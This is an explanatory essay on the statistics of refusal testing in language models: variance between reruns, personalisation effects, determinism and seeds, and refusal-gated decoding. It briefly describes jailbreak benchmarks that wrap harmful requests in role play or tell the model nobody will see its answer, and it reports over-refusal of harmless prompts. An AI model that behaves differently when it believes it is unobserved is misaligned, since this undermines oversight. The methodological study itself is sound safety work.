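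## What chance does to refusal rates and to comparisons between two runs

Testers usually publish one refusal rate for a whole prompt set. That rate can stay almost the same between two runs even when dozens of prompts change labels.

Suppose a model always refuses 320 of 400 items and refuses each of the other 80 half the time. With one sample per item and a perfect grader, a run should contain about 320 + 40 = 360 refusals, a rate of 90%.

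### The variance of a refusal rate

Let p_i be the refusal probability of item i. The average of K independent samples of that item has a variance of p_i(1 − p_i)/K. Let W be the mean of p_i(1 − p_i) over all N items, which is the within-item variance. The refusal rate averages the N items, so its variance is

W / (NK)

This formula applies when the tester cares only about those N items. If they are a random selection from a larger pool of similar requests, a different selection could have contained more borderline items or fewer. That possibility adds the between-item variance B, which is the variance of p_i across items:

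(B + W/K) / N

In the example, a fifth of the items have a variance of 0.25 and the rest have none, so W is 0.05. The average refusal probability, R, is 0.9, so B is 0.8 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.04. W and B always add up to R(1 − R), which is 0.09 here. The standard error for new items sampled once each is therefore the usual √[R(1 − R)/N], however the variance is split between W and B. That formula overstates the standard error for a rerun of the same items.

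The right variance to use depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar ones. A claim that a model refuses 90% of these 400 requests involves only W, while a claim that it refuses 90% of requests of this kind also involves B.

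### More samples or more items

The table gives the standard error of the example's refusal rate, in percentage points, for both kinds of claim. The values hold if any added items have the same mix of refusal probabilities as the original items.

| Items | Samples per item | Responses | These items only | All similar requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 1.12 | 1.50 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
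| 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Taking more samples per item keeps reducing the error for a fixed set of items, but for a claim about similar requests, the error on 400 items cannot fall below √(0.04/400), or 1 point. Taking one sample of each of 2,000 different items gives a much smaller error than taking five samples of each of 400.

New items can be expensive, however, because someone has to write and check them. If a new item costs as much as c responses, the number of samples per item that gives the smallest error for a given budget is

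K = √(c · W/B)

With W = 0.05, B = 0.04 and c = 20, five samples per item is best. If adding items takes no extra work, one sample of each is best. Taking more samples from an unrepresentative set of items only makes the estimate for that set more precise.

### How the variance splits in real tests

Wang measured variation within items, called prediction noise, and variation between items, called data noise, across many tests and more than 100,000 pairs of models. The main finding is that prediction noise is usually larger when two models answer the same questions. On the maths problems in MATH500, where each model gave about 1,000 answers per question, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise.

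This result concerns differences between models, so it does not mean that W usually exceeds B for one model. If two models find the same questions hard, much of the between-item variance cancels when a tester subtracts one score from the other. The variance of the difference is

[D + (W₁ + W₂)/K] / N

Here D is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' probabilities, and W₁ and W₂ are the models' within-item variances. D is small when the models are similar, so extra samples per item help a comparison more than a single rate. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that a model scoring about 50% must beat another by 11 points to reach statistical significance if the tester ignores that both models answered the same questions. Accounting for this pairing reduces the required margin to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per question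 reduces it to between 2 and 4.

The split also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, while the total hardly changed.

All of Wang's data come from tests of correct answers. Refusal sets could differ because models refuse most plainly harmful requests nearly every time. Larsen's results allow a rough estimate for such a set. From the flip rates and stability indices at a temperature of 1.0, one can estimate how many items would get different labels in two single-sample runs. The table converts this into the within-item share of the total variance, W/(B + W), counting partial answers as answers:

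| Model | Items that change between two runs, three labels | Within-item share of variance, two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 6% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9% | 47% |

The last column is approximate because it uses refusal rates pooled over all four temperatures, assumes that merging two labels reduces flips equally in every model, and counts random grading errors as within-item variance. Still, differences between items seem to account for most of the variance in three of the four models. For Llama, taking unlimited samples of each item would reduce the standard error of an estimate for similar requests by only about 14%, whereas doubling the number of items would reduce it by 29%.

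*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) found a similar split when it ran an unchanged coding agent on 128 tasks, with eight attempts per task across two sessions. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10. Within-task variation was 34% of the variance that the R(1 − R) formula predicts, so the standard error of a session's score was 1.01 points instead of 1.75. The two sessions' scores differed by 1.17 points, which is consistent with the smaller standard error.

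### Two identical runs

If a tester runs the 400 items twice without changing anything, the flip formula gives each of the 80 mixed items a 50% chance of getting different labels. About 40 items should therefore flip, about 20 from refused to answered and 20 from answered to refused. Only the difference between these two counts changes the refusal rate.

Suppose two identical runs on 400 prompts give different labels for 40 of them. If each flip is independent and equally likely to add or remove a refusal, the difference in refusal counts has a variance of 40. Its standard deviation is √40, or about 6.3 refusals, which is 1.6 percentage points. A tenth of the labels can therefore change while the refusal rate moves only from 90.5% to 89%, for example. About 95% of the time, the two rates will differ by no more than 3.1 points.

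A tester can measure chance variation by repeating a run and counting the items, F, on which the two runs disagree. The standard deviation of the difference between their refusal counts is about √F, and W is about F/(2N). Comparing only the total scores of a few runs is far less reliable. In Wang's simulation of five runs on 100 evenly split questions, a noise estimate based on the five totals had about 500 times the variance of one based on the individual answers.

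The gap grows when a tester compares the highest and lowest of several results. Among four identical runs of the 400 items, the highest and lowest results differ by 2.3 points on average, compared with 1.3 points between two runs. Zhang and colleagues simulated four identical models with 100 harmful requests each and found a median gap of 8 points between the highest and lowest when every request had the same chance of refusal.

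The conclusion can depend on whether every item is assumed to have the same refusal probability. On disguised harmful requests, the four real models' refusal rates also spanned 8 points. When Zhang and colleagues gave every item the same probability, identical models produced a gap at least that large 12% of the time, so the real gap looked like chance. When they gave each item its own probability, identical models produced such a gap only 3% of the time.

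### Refused items that are answered the second time

A tester who looks only at the items refused in the first run sees half of the flips. In the example, the refused items are the 320 stable ones and about 40 of the mixed ones. In an identical second run, the model should answer about 20 of these 360. A tester who updated the model or changed the system prompt between the runs could wrongly attribute the loss of those 20 refusals, or 5.6%, to the change, even though the model's refusal probabilities stayed the same.

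Selecting items by their first labels distorts the result, as it does in Jordan's two-stage screen. The true average refusal probability of the 360 items is (320 + 40 × 0.5)/360, or 94.4%, not 100%. About 20 of the 40 items that the model first answered should become refusals, so a tester who followed only those 40 would see what looked like improved safety.

The simplest remedy is to compare the two conditions on all 400 items. If a study needs items that the model normally refuses, the tester can select them with one run and then rerun both conditions on that set. In the example, the fair baseline is about 340 refusals out of 360. Keeping only items refused five times out of five also helps, because on average only 2.5 of the 80 mixed items remain, and an unchanged rerun should contain one or two answers.

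### Comparing answers with and without a user profile

Some assistants store facts about a user and add them to later prompts. To find out whether this affects refusals, a tester might run the 400 items once without a stored profile and once with one. Even if the profile has no effect, about 40 items should flip by chance, so a list of 40 requests that "changed with the profile" would not be evidence of an effect.

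The control is to run each condition again unchanged. The tester then has two runs without the profile and two with it, and can compare flips between conditions with flips within each condition. Suppose an item has refusal probability p₁ without the profile and p₂ with it. Its chance of a flip between conditions is p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁), and its chances of a flip within each condition are 2p₁(1 − p₁) and 2p₂(1 − p₂). Subtracting the average of the last two from the first leaves

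(p₁ − p₂)²

The excess is zero if the profile leaves every item's probability unchanged, and positive otherwise. The table applies this to the 400 items:

| What the profile does | Flips between conditions | Flips without profile | Flips with profile | Excess | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes all 80 mixed items certain refusals | 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 | +10 points |
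| Makes 40 mixed items certain refusals and 40 certain answers | 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Makes 40 stable refusals evenly split | 60 | 40 | 60 | 10 | −5 points |

The top three rows have the same number of flips between conditions and the same baseline without the profile. A tester who reran only the prompts without the profile would find no excess flips in any of these rows and miss two large effects. The refusal rate would not reveal the effect in the third row either.

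The excess also varies by chance. With two runs per condition, the tester can average the flips over all four pairings of a run with the profile and a run without it. With this averaging, the excess in the example has a standard deviation of about 4 items if the profile has no effect. An excess of 20 would be strong evidence that the profile changes some refusal probabilities, but an excess of 5 would not.

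A clear excess of flips does not show which items were affected, because most of the items that flipped may have been mixed all along. It also does not show whether the model has become more or less willing to answer. A small shift on many items hardly changes the excess. If the profile lowered every item's refusal probability by 0.05, the expected excess would be only 400 × 0.05² = 1 item, although the refusal rate would fall by 5 points. The tester therefore needs to check both the flips and the rate.

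The reruns should also cover the same period as the comparison. If all the runs with the profile come a week later, a model update or different server traffic could produce an excess. *Contain, Conform, Compare* avoided this by putting the unchanged baseline in the same job queue as the versions under test.

### What studies of personalisation have done

*Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) used reruns of the same prompt as a baseline, though it studied recommendations instead of refusals. It measured the overlap between two sets of recommended brands as the number of brands in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.50 to 0.61 for reruns, 0.42 to 0.51 for the same persona and 0.22 to 0.35 for different personas. The rerun figures used 30 runs and the persona figures 10, and smaller samples tend to overlap less,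 so the same-persona figure is the fairer baseline. The overlap for different personas is still clearly below it.

Two studies of personalised refusals report no such rerun, and the omission affects their conclusions differently. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave eight models 176 harmful tasks that involve using software tools. Each model received the tasks with no user description, with a short generic biography, and with the same biography plus a sentence disclosing a mental health condition.

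Yildirim tested the changes in refusal with McNemar's test, which compares how many items changed in each direction and ignores the items that stayed the same. If a profile has no effect, each change is equally likely to go either way, however many mixed items there are. The test therefore allows for chance changes without a rerun, as long as the runs are independent and nothing else differed between them.

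Adding the disclosure raised GPT-5.2's refusal rate on the harmful tasks from 52.8% to 59.1%, a net change of 11 tasks. Yildirim's p-value of 0.161 for this change implies that 51 tasks flipped, 31 towards refusing and 20 away from it. Without a rerun, nobody can tell how many of these flips the disclosure caused, because two runs with the same biography might also have differed on about 50 tasks.

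The generic biography, which served as a control, raised DeepSeek 3.2's refusal rate from 47.7% to 56.8%, an increase that remained significant after correction for testing eight models. The disclosure raised the rate further to 61.9%, but that increase was not significant. Without the biography condition, the whole 14-point rise would have seemed to come from the disclosure.

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems with a version that had no memory, on 750 harmful queries. Memory raised the share of harmful answers by 15.8% to 243.7% in relative terms. The smallest of these increases, for GPT-4o mini, was from 23.1% to 26.8%, or 3.7 percentage points. For each model, all five systems are compared with the same single result without memory, so an unusually low result would exaggerate all five increases.

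Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern. The results without memory appear to come from one response per query. Even if every query in a category had the same chance of a harmful answer, which would make chance variation as large as possible, the standard error of that 3.7-point difference would be about 1.5 points. DeepSeek-V3.2's largest increase, from 9.0% to 30.9%, is far larger than chance would plausibly produce. The results for single categories are less certain. With the same memory system, GPT-4o mini's share of harmful answers about self-harm rose from 16.0% to 17.5%, and a rerun with nothing changed could easily show a rise that large.

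Reruns also cannot show which part of a user profile affects refusals, because they repeat the profile's incidental details. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) addressed this by comparing different sets of introductions that a model had written for users of the same identity. Refusals differed significantly between these sets for requests for censored information, but not for politically controversial requests. For censored information, a difference between one set written for Black users and one written for White users could therefore have come from details other than race, even if it was larger than the difference between reruns of the same prompts.

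## Whether to remove the randomness or measure it

Testers need to rerun an unchanged test only because the same request can get different responses. If a server always returned the same text, a rerun would show no flips, and one response per item might seem enough. Whether such a server would improve a refusal test depends on what the tester wants to keep the same.

### Three kinds of stability

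Joshi and colleagues separate three goals that people often treat as one:

- *Bitwise determinism* means that the same request always gets exactly the same text, whatever else the server is processing.
- *Distributional reproducibility* means that the texts may differ but each kind of response keeps its probability. In a refusal test, an item's refusal probability p stays the same from one server or day to the next.
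- *Semantic stability* means that the meaning or the decision stays the same, both when a user repeats a request and when the wording changes slightly.

A system can have one of these without the others. An item with p = 0.5 on every server has a reproducible distribution, but two samples will get different labels half the time. In Larsen's greedy runs, decisions were far more stable than wording. A bitwise-deterministic server may refuse a request every time and answer a paraphrase of it every time.

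The goals also require different amounts of testing. Two different texts are enough to disprove bitwise determinism. But a tester needs about 390 samples before a change and 390 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that an item's p has moved from 0.5 to 0.6, at the usual 5% significance level.

### The case for identical output

Thinking Machines starts from the premise that science depends on reproducible results. It attributes differences between greedy responses to the server's load, which is not part of the user's request. It argues that engineers can remove these differences without slowing inference too much, as its batch-invariant kernels did. It adds that people who tolerate small unexplained differences will also overlook real faults, like a programmer who responds to a failed test by increasing the error it allows.

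Thinking Machines' main evidence that such differences matter comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses, receives scores for them and adjusts its weights to score higher. The software that generates the responses and the software that adjusts the weights usually compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. When Thinking Machines trained a model on maths problems without correcting for these differences, the model's scores collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when it corrected for them by reweighting, as in importance sampling, and also when both programs computed identical numbers. The comparison seems to rest on one run of each kind.

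Joshi and colleagues oppose determinism as a general norm but accept it for debugging, regression testing and exact replay. In a regression test, a developer reruns a test after a change that should have no effect, such as a software update. If the server is deterministic, a single changed response proves that the update had an effect. Otherwise, the developer has to distinguish that effect from flips that happen anyway.

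Exact replay matters most for rare responses. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 samples. If the server is deterministic and the developer recorded the seed, the developer can reproduce that answer immediately and look for its cause. Otherwise, the developer needs 10,000 samples on average to see another one.

### The case for measuring the distribution

Joshi and colleagues conclude that a model can pass a safety test with one fixed response per item and still give users harmful answers, because most users receive sampled responses and can ask again if they dislike the first one. If the single response in a greedy test is a refusal, the test records no risk for that item, even if the model would answer in one sample out of a hundred. A user who requested 16 samples of such an item would have a 15% chance of getting at least one answer.

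This is a good argument against relying on greedy decoding, but not against using batch-invariant kernels. Joshi and colleagues use greedy decoding as their deterministic condition and describe it as the kind of inference that such kernels are meant to provide. But the kernels also work with sampling, so a tester can remove the server's numerical variation and still measure the model's distribution. For example, the tester can draw 100 responses with 100 recorded seeds on a deterministic server, estimate p from them, and reproduce any one of them exactly.

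Their safety experiment compares one greedy response with eight samples for each prompt. The prompts come from collections such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Some ask for harmful help directly, and others wrap the same request in a story or a role play. Some versions also tell the model that a safety team will check its response, or that nobody will ever see it. The first two columns of figures below come from Joshi and colleagues, and the others follow from them:

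| Model | Harmful greedy response | Harmful greedy response or sample | Share of these prompts that greedy decoding missed | Prompts with a safe greedy response that gave a harmful sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 20% | 38% |
| Vicuna 7B | 52% | 70% | 26% | 38% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% | 45% | 36% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19% | 45% | 58% | 32% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 13% | 40% | 68% | 31% |
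| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 32% | 81% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 89% | 26% |

Joshi and colleagues emphasise the share of risk that greedy decoding missed, which they call the illusion index, and conclude that this share is larger in stronger models. But sampling adds between 25 and 27 percentage points for each of the bottom five models, so the index rises among them mainly because their greedy responses are less often harmful. The last column is also evidence against the conclusion, because a safe greedy response from DeepSeek-R1-Distill was a better sign of safe samples than one from Phi-2.

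The figures are weak evidence about these models. Joshi and colleagues introduce the pattern with the words "In our simulations" and do not state how many prompts they used. In one passage they describe both DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Phi-2 as often giving harmful responses under greedy decoding, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill has the lowest rate of such responses among the seven models. The general point does not depend on this experiment, because Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per request and also found many harmful responses that greedy decoding had missed.

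### Two prompts that differ by one word

A thought experiment shows how a perfectly reproducible result can mislead. Two prompts differ by one irrelevant word, and the first token of the response settles whether the model refuses:

| First token | Leads to | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | Refusal | 24% | 23% |
| "Unfortunately" | Refusal | 26% | 27% |
| "Sure" | Answer | 27% | 26% |
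| "Here" | Answer | 23% | 24% |

Under sampling at a temperature of 1.0, the model refuses each prompt with probability p = 0.5. Under greedy decoding, it starts its response with "Sure" for prompt A and "Unfortunately" for prompt B, so it answers the first and refuses the second. On a deterministic server, repeating each prompt a thousand times would produce the same response every time and add no information beyond the first run. The different greedy results also don't indicate a difference in p under sampling, since p is the same for both prompts.

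The greedy result holds for greedy decoding, so if a company served the model that way, its users would get an answer to one wording and a refusal of the other. But the result doesn't apply to users who receive sampled responses, and it doesn't show that the extra word makes the model more cautious.

Determinism also makes an unchanged rerun useless as a control. In the set of 400 items with 80 evenly split ones, suppose that an irrelevant word has a one-half probability of changing the greedy outcome of each split item. About 40 items will flip when a tester adds the word, and none will flip on an unchanged rerun, so all 40 flips would look like effects of the word's meaning. A better control is to test several other irrelevant words. If each of them also flips about 40 items, the first word had no special effect.

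Joshi and colleagues have some evidence that greedy results depend more on wording, although it comes from language-understanding tasks, not refusals. They divided each model's accuracy on reworded questions by its accuracy on the originals. For Claude, this ratio was between 0.79 and 0.82 under greedy decoding, and between 0.85 and 0.91 when they took the majority of ten sampled answers. The majority vote combines ten responses, so a single sample might be less robust.

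### Reusing a seed across two prompts

Giving two different prompts the same seed does not reliably keep the randomness equal in a language model, because the same random number can pick different tokens for each prompt. The method works well in many simulations, where a shared seed exposes both versions to the same random numbers. Hydari and Iqbal's argument that a seed makes sampling repeatable holds only when the texts and the token probabilities match. Two different prompts have different texts and usually different token probabilities.

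Consider two other prompts with three possible first tokens, laid out along the line from 0 to 1 in the order of the model's vocabulary:

| First token | Leads to | Draws that pick it, prompt C | Draws that pick it, prompt D |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Here" | Answer | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 |
| "Sorry" | Refusal | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| "Sure" | Answer | 0.7 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |

Both prompts have p = 0.5, but a draw of 0.25 leads to a refusal of prompt C and an answer to prompt D, and a draw of 0.75 does the reverse. With a shared seed, the labels differ for 20% of draws, compared with 50% if each prompt has its own seed. If "Sorry" came first in the vocabulary, it would cover 0 to 0.5 for both prompts, and the labels would never differ. The number of flips therefore depends on the arbitrary order of the vocabulary as well as on the prompts.

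Once the two responses differ, the remaining shared draws apply to different texts and no longer correspond. A model that reasons first may make hundreds of draws before deciding whether to refuse, so a shared seed probably does little to align its decisions.

Sharing a seed doesn't bias the comparison of refusal rates. In the example, half of the differing draws produce a refusal only for prompt C and half only for prompt D. But the tester loses a baseline for the number of flips. For two prompts with p = 0.5, the chance flip rate under a shared seed could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on where their refusing tokens fall on the line. An unchanged rerun with the same seed can't supply the baseline, because on a deterministic server it reproduces every response.

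Using one seed for all the items in a run causes a different problem, because every item then starts with the same draw. In an extreme case, the refusing token might occupy the interval from 0 to 0.5 in all 80 split items. The model would then refuse all 80 or answer all 80, and the measured refusal rate for the 400 items would be either 100% or 80%, when the true rate is 90%. A tester can avoid both problems by giving every sample its own seed and recording it.

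### Settling the refusal first

Howard and colleagues remove the randomness from only some responses. Their method, *refusal-gated decoding*, is meant for services that use high temperatures to get more varied text but want the model to keep refusing what it refuses under greedy decoding. It works in three steps:

1. The model starts a greedy response, and the software compares the text with a list of known refusal openings after each token.
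2. If the text stops matching every opening on the list, the software discards it and samples a new response to the original prompt at the chosen temperature.
3. If the text still matches when the response ends or reaches 128 tokens, the user receives that greedy refusal.

A response that begins with "I" could still become "I cannot", so the greedy attempt continues. If the next word is "think", the attempt ends and the response restarts. Restarting takes little computation because the server keeps its calculations for the prompt. For prompts the models did not refuse, the method added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time, whereas writing a full greedy response first nearly doubled it.

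At a temperature of 2.0, ordinary sampling kept an average of 91.9% of greedy refusals across seven models and three prompt collections, and the gated method kept 98.3%. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of refused prompts produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples under ordinary sampling, compared with 1.5% to 11.9% under the gated method.

Most of the remaining failures start when the list misses a refusal. The list missed 20.3% of Qwen 2.5 7B's greedy refusals, though most of the responses sampled in their place were also refusals. Batching and caching can also change the greedy attempt, because it ran on an ordinary server. In 23 of 715 missed refusals, the greedy attempt began differently from the model's earlier greedy response to the same prompt.

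The method fixes refusals but not answers. When the greedy response is not a refusal, the new sample can still be one. In the one-word example, gating would turn prompt B into a certain refusal, provided that "Unfortunately" is on the list, and leave prompt A at p = 0.5. Two prompts with equal refusal probabilities would then have unequal ones. The effect on whole prompt sets is similar, as these results at a temperature of 2.0 show:

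| Model and collection | Harmful prompts refused: greedy | Sampled | Gated | Harmless prompts answered: greedy | Sampled | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B, WildJailbreak | 88.3% | 78.7% | 89.2% | 91.9% | 84.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, JailbreakBench | 95.0% | 94.1% | 96.8% | 71.0% | 76.6% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest | 96.0% | 91.3% | 96.3% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildJailbreak | 73.7% | 71.9% | 75.7% | 94.2% | 93.0% | 91.9% |

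In all four rows, the gated method refuses more harmful prompts and answers fewer harmless ones than either greedy decoding or sampling. It keeps nearly all the greedy refusals, including the mistaken ones, and sampling then adds refusals among the remaining prompts. With the gated method, Gemma 4 E4B leaves about eight more of JailbreakBench's 100 harmless prompts unanswered than it does under ordinary sampling. The method also does little about harmful prompts that a model answers under greedy decoding. Llama 3.1 8B still fails to refuse about a quarter of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts.

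Howard and colleagues checked their graders against three people on 50 responses. The graders matched the majority on 45, and marked the other five as refusals when the majority did not. Some of the greedy "refusals" that the method preserves may therefore be responses most people would not call refusals.

### What outside testers can control

All these methods require control of the decoding software, but testers of a commercial service have only the settings that the provider offers. Joshi and colleagues describe two that OpenAI introduced for this purpose: a seed, and a "system fingerprint" that helps users notice changes to the system behind the model. Even with both, OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" output. Hydari and Iqbal also describe seeds on commercial services as a best-effort control.

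These accounts rely on OpenAI documents from 2023 and 2024. Providers can add or withdraw a setting with any new model, so the accounts do not establish what the hosted models of late 2026 accept. A tester has to check the current documentation for the exact model, and the value of each setting depends on the purpose of the test:

| Control | What it makes possible | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
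| Temperature | Measuring p at a chosen setting | Whether greedy responses will repeat |
| Seed | Trying to reproduce a particular response | Whether the server computes the same probabilities again |
| Backend identifier | Separating results from before and after a reported change | Differences between batches on the same backend |
| Dated model version | Testing the same model later | Changes to the servers or to outside filters |

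A tester can check whether the seed has an effect by sending one request 20 times with the same seed and 20 times with different seeds. If the first 20 responses are identical and the others vary, it does. By the same calculation as for a run of refusals, up to about 14% of repeats with the same seed could still differ.

A tester who has none of these controls can still estimate the refusal probability that ordinary users face by sending each item many times at the default settings. As with reruns, the conditions being compared should be tested over the same period, and recording the time of each response helps reveal a change partway through. The estimate applies only to the default settings during that period, and it does not separate variation due to sampling from variation due to the server.
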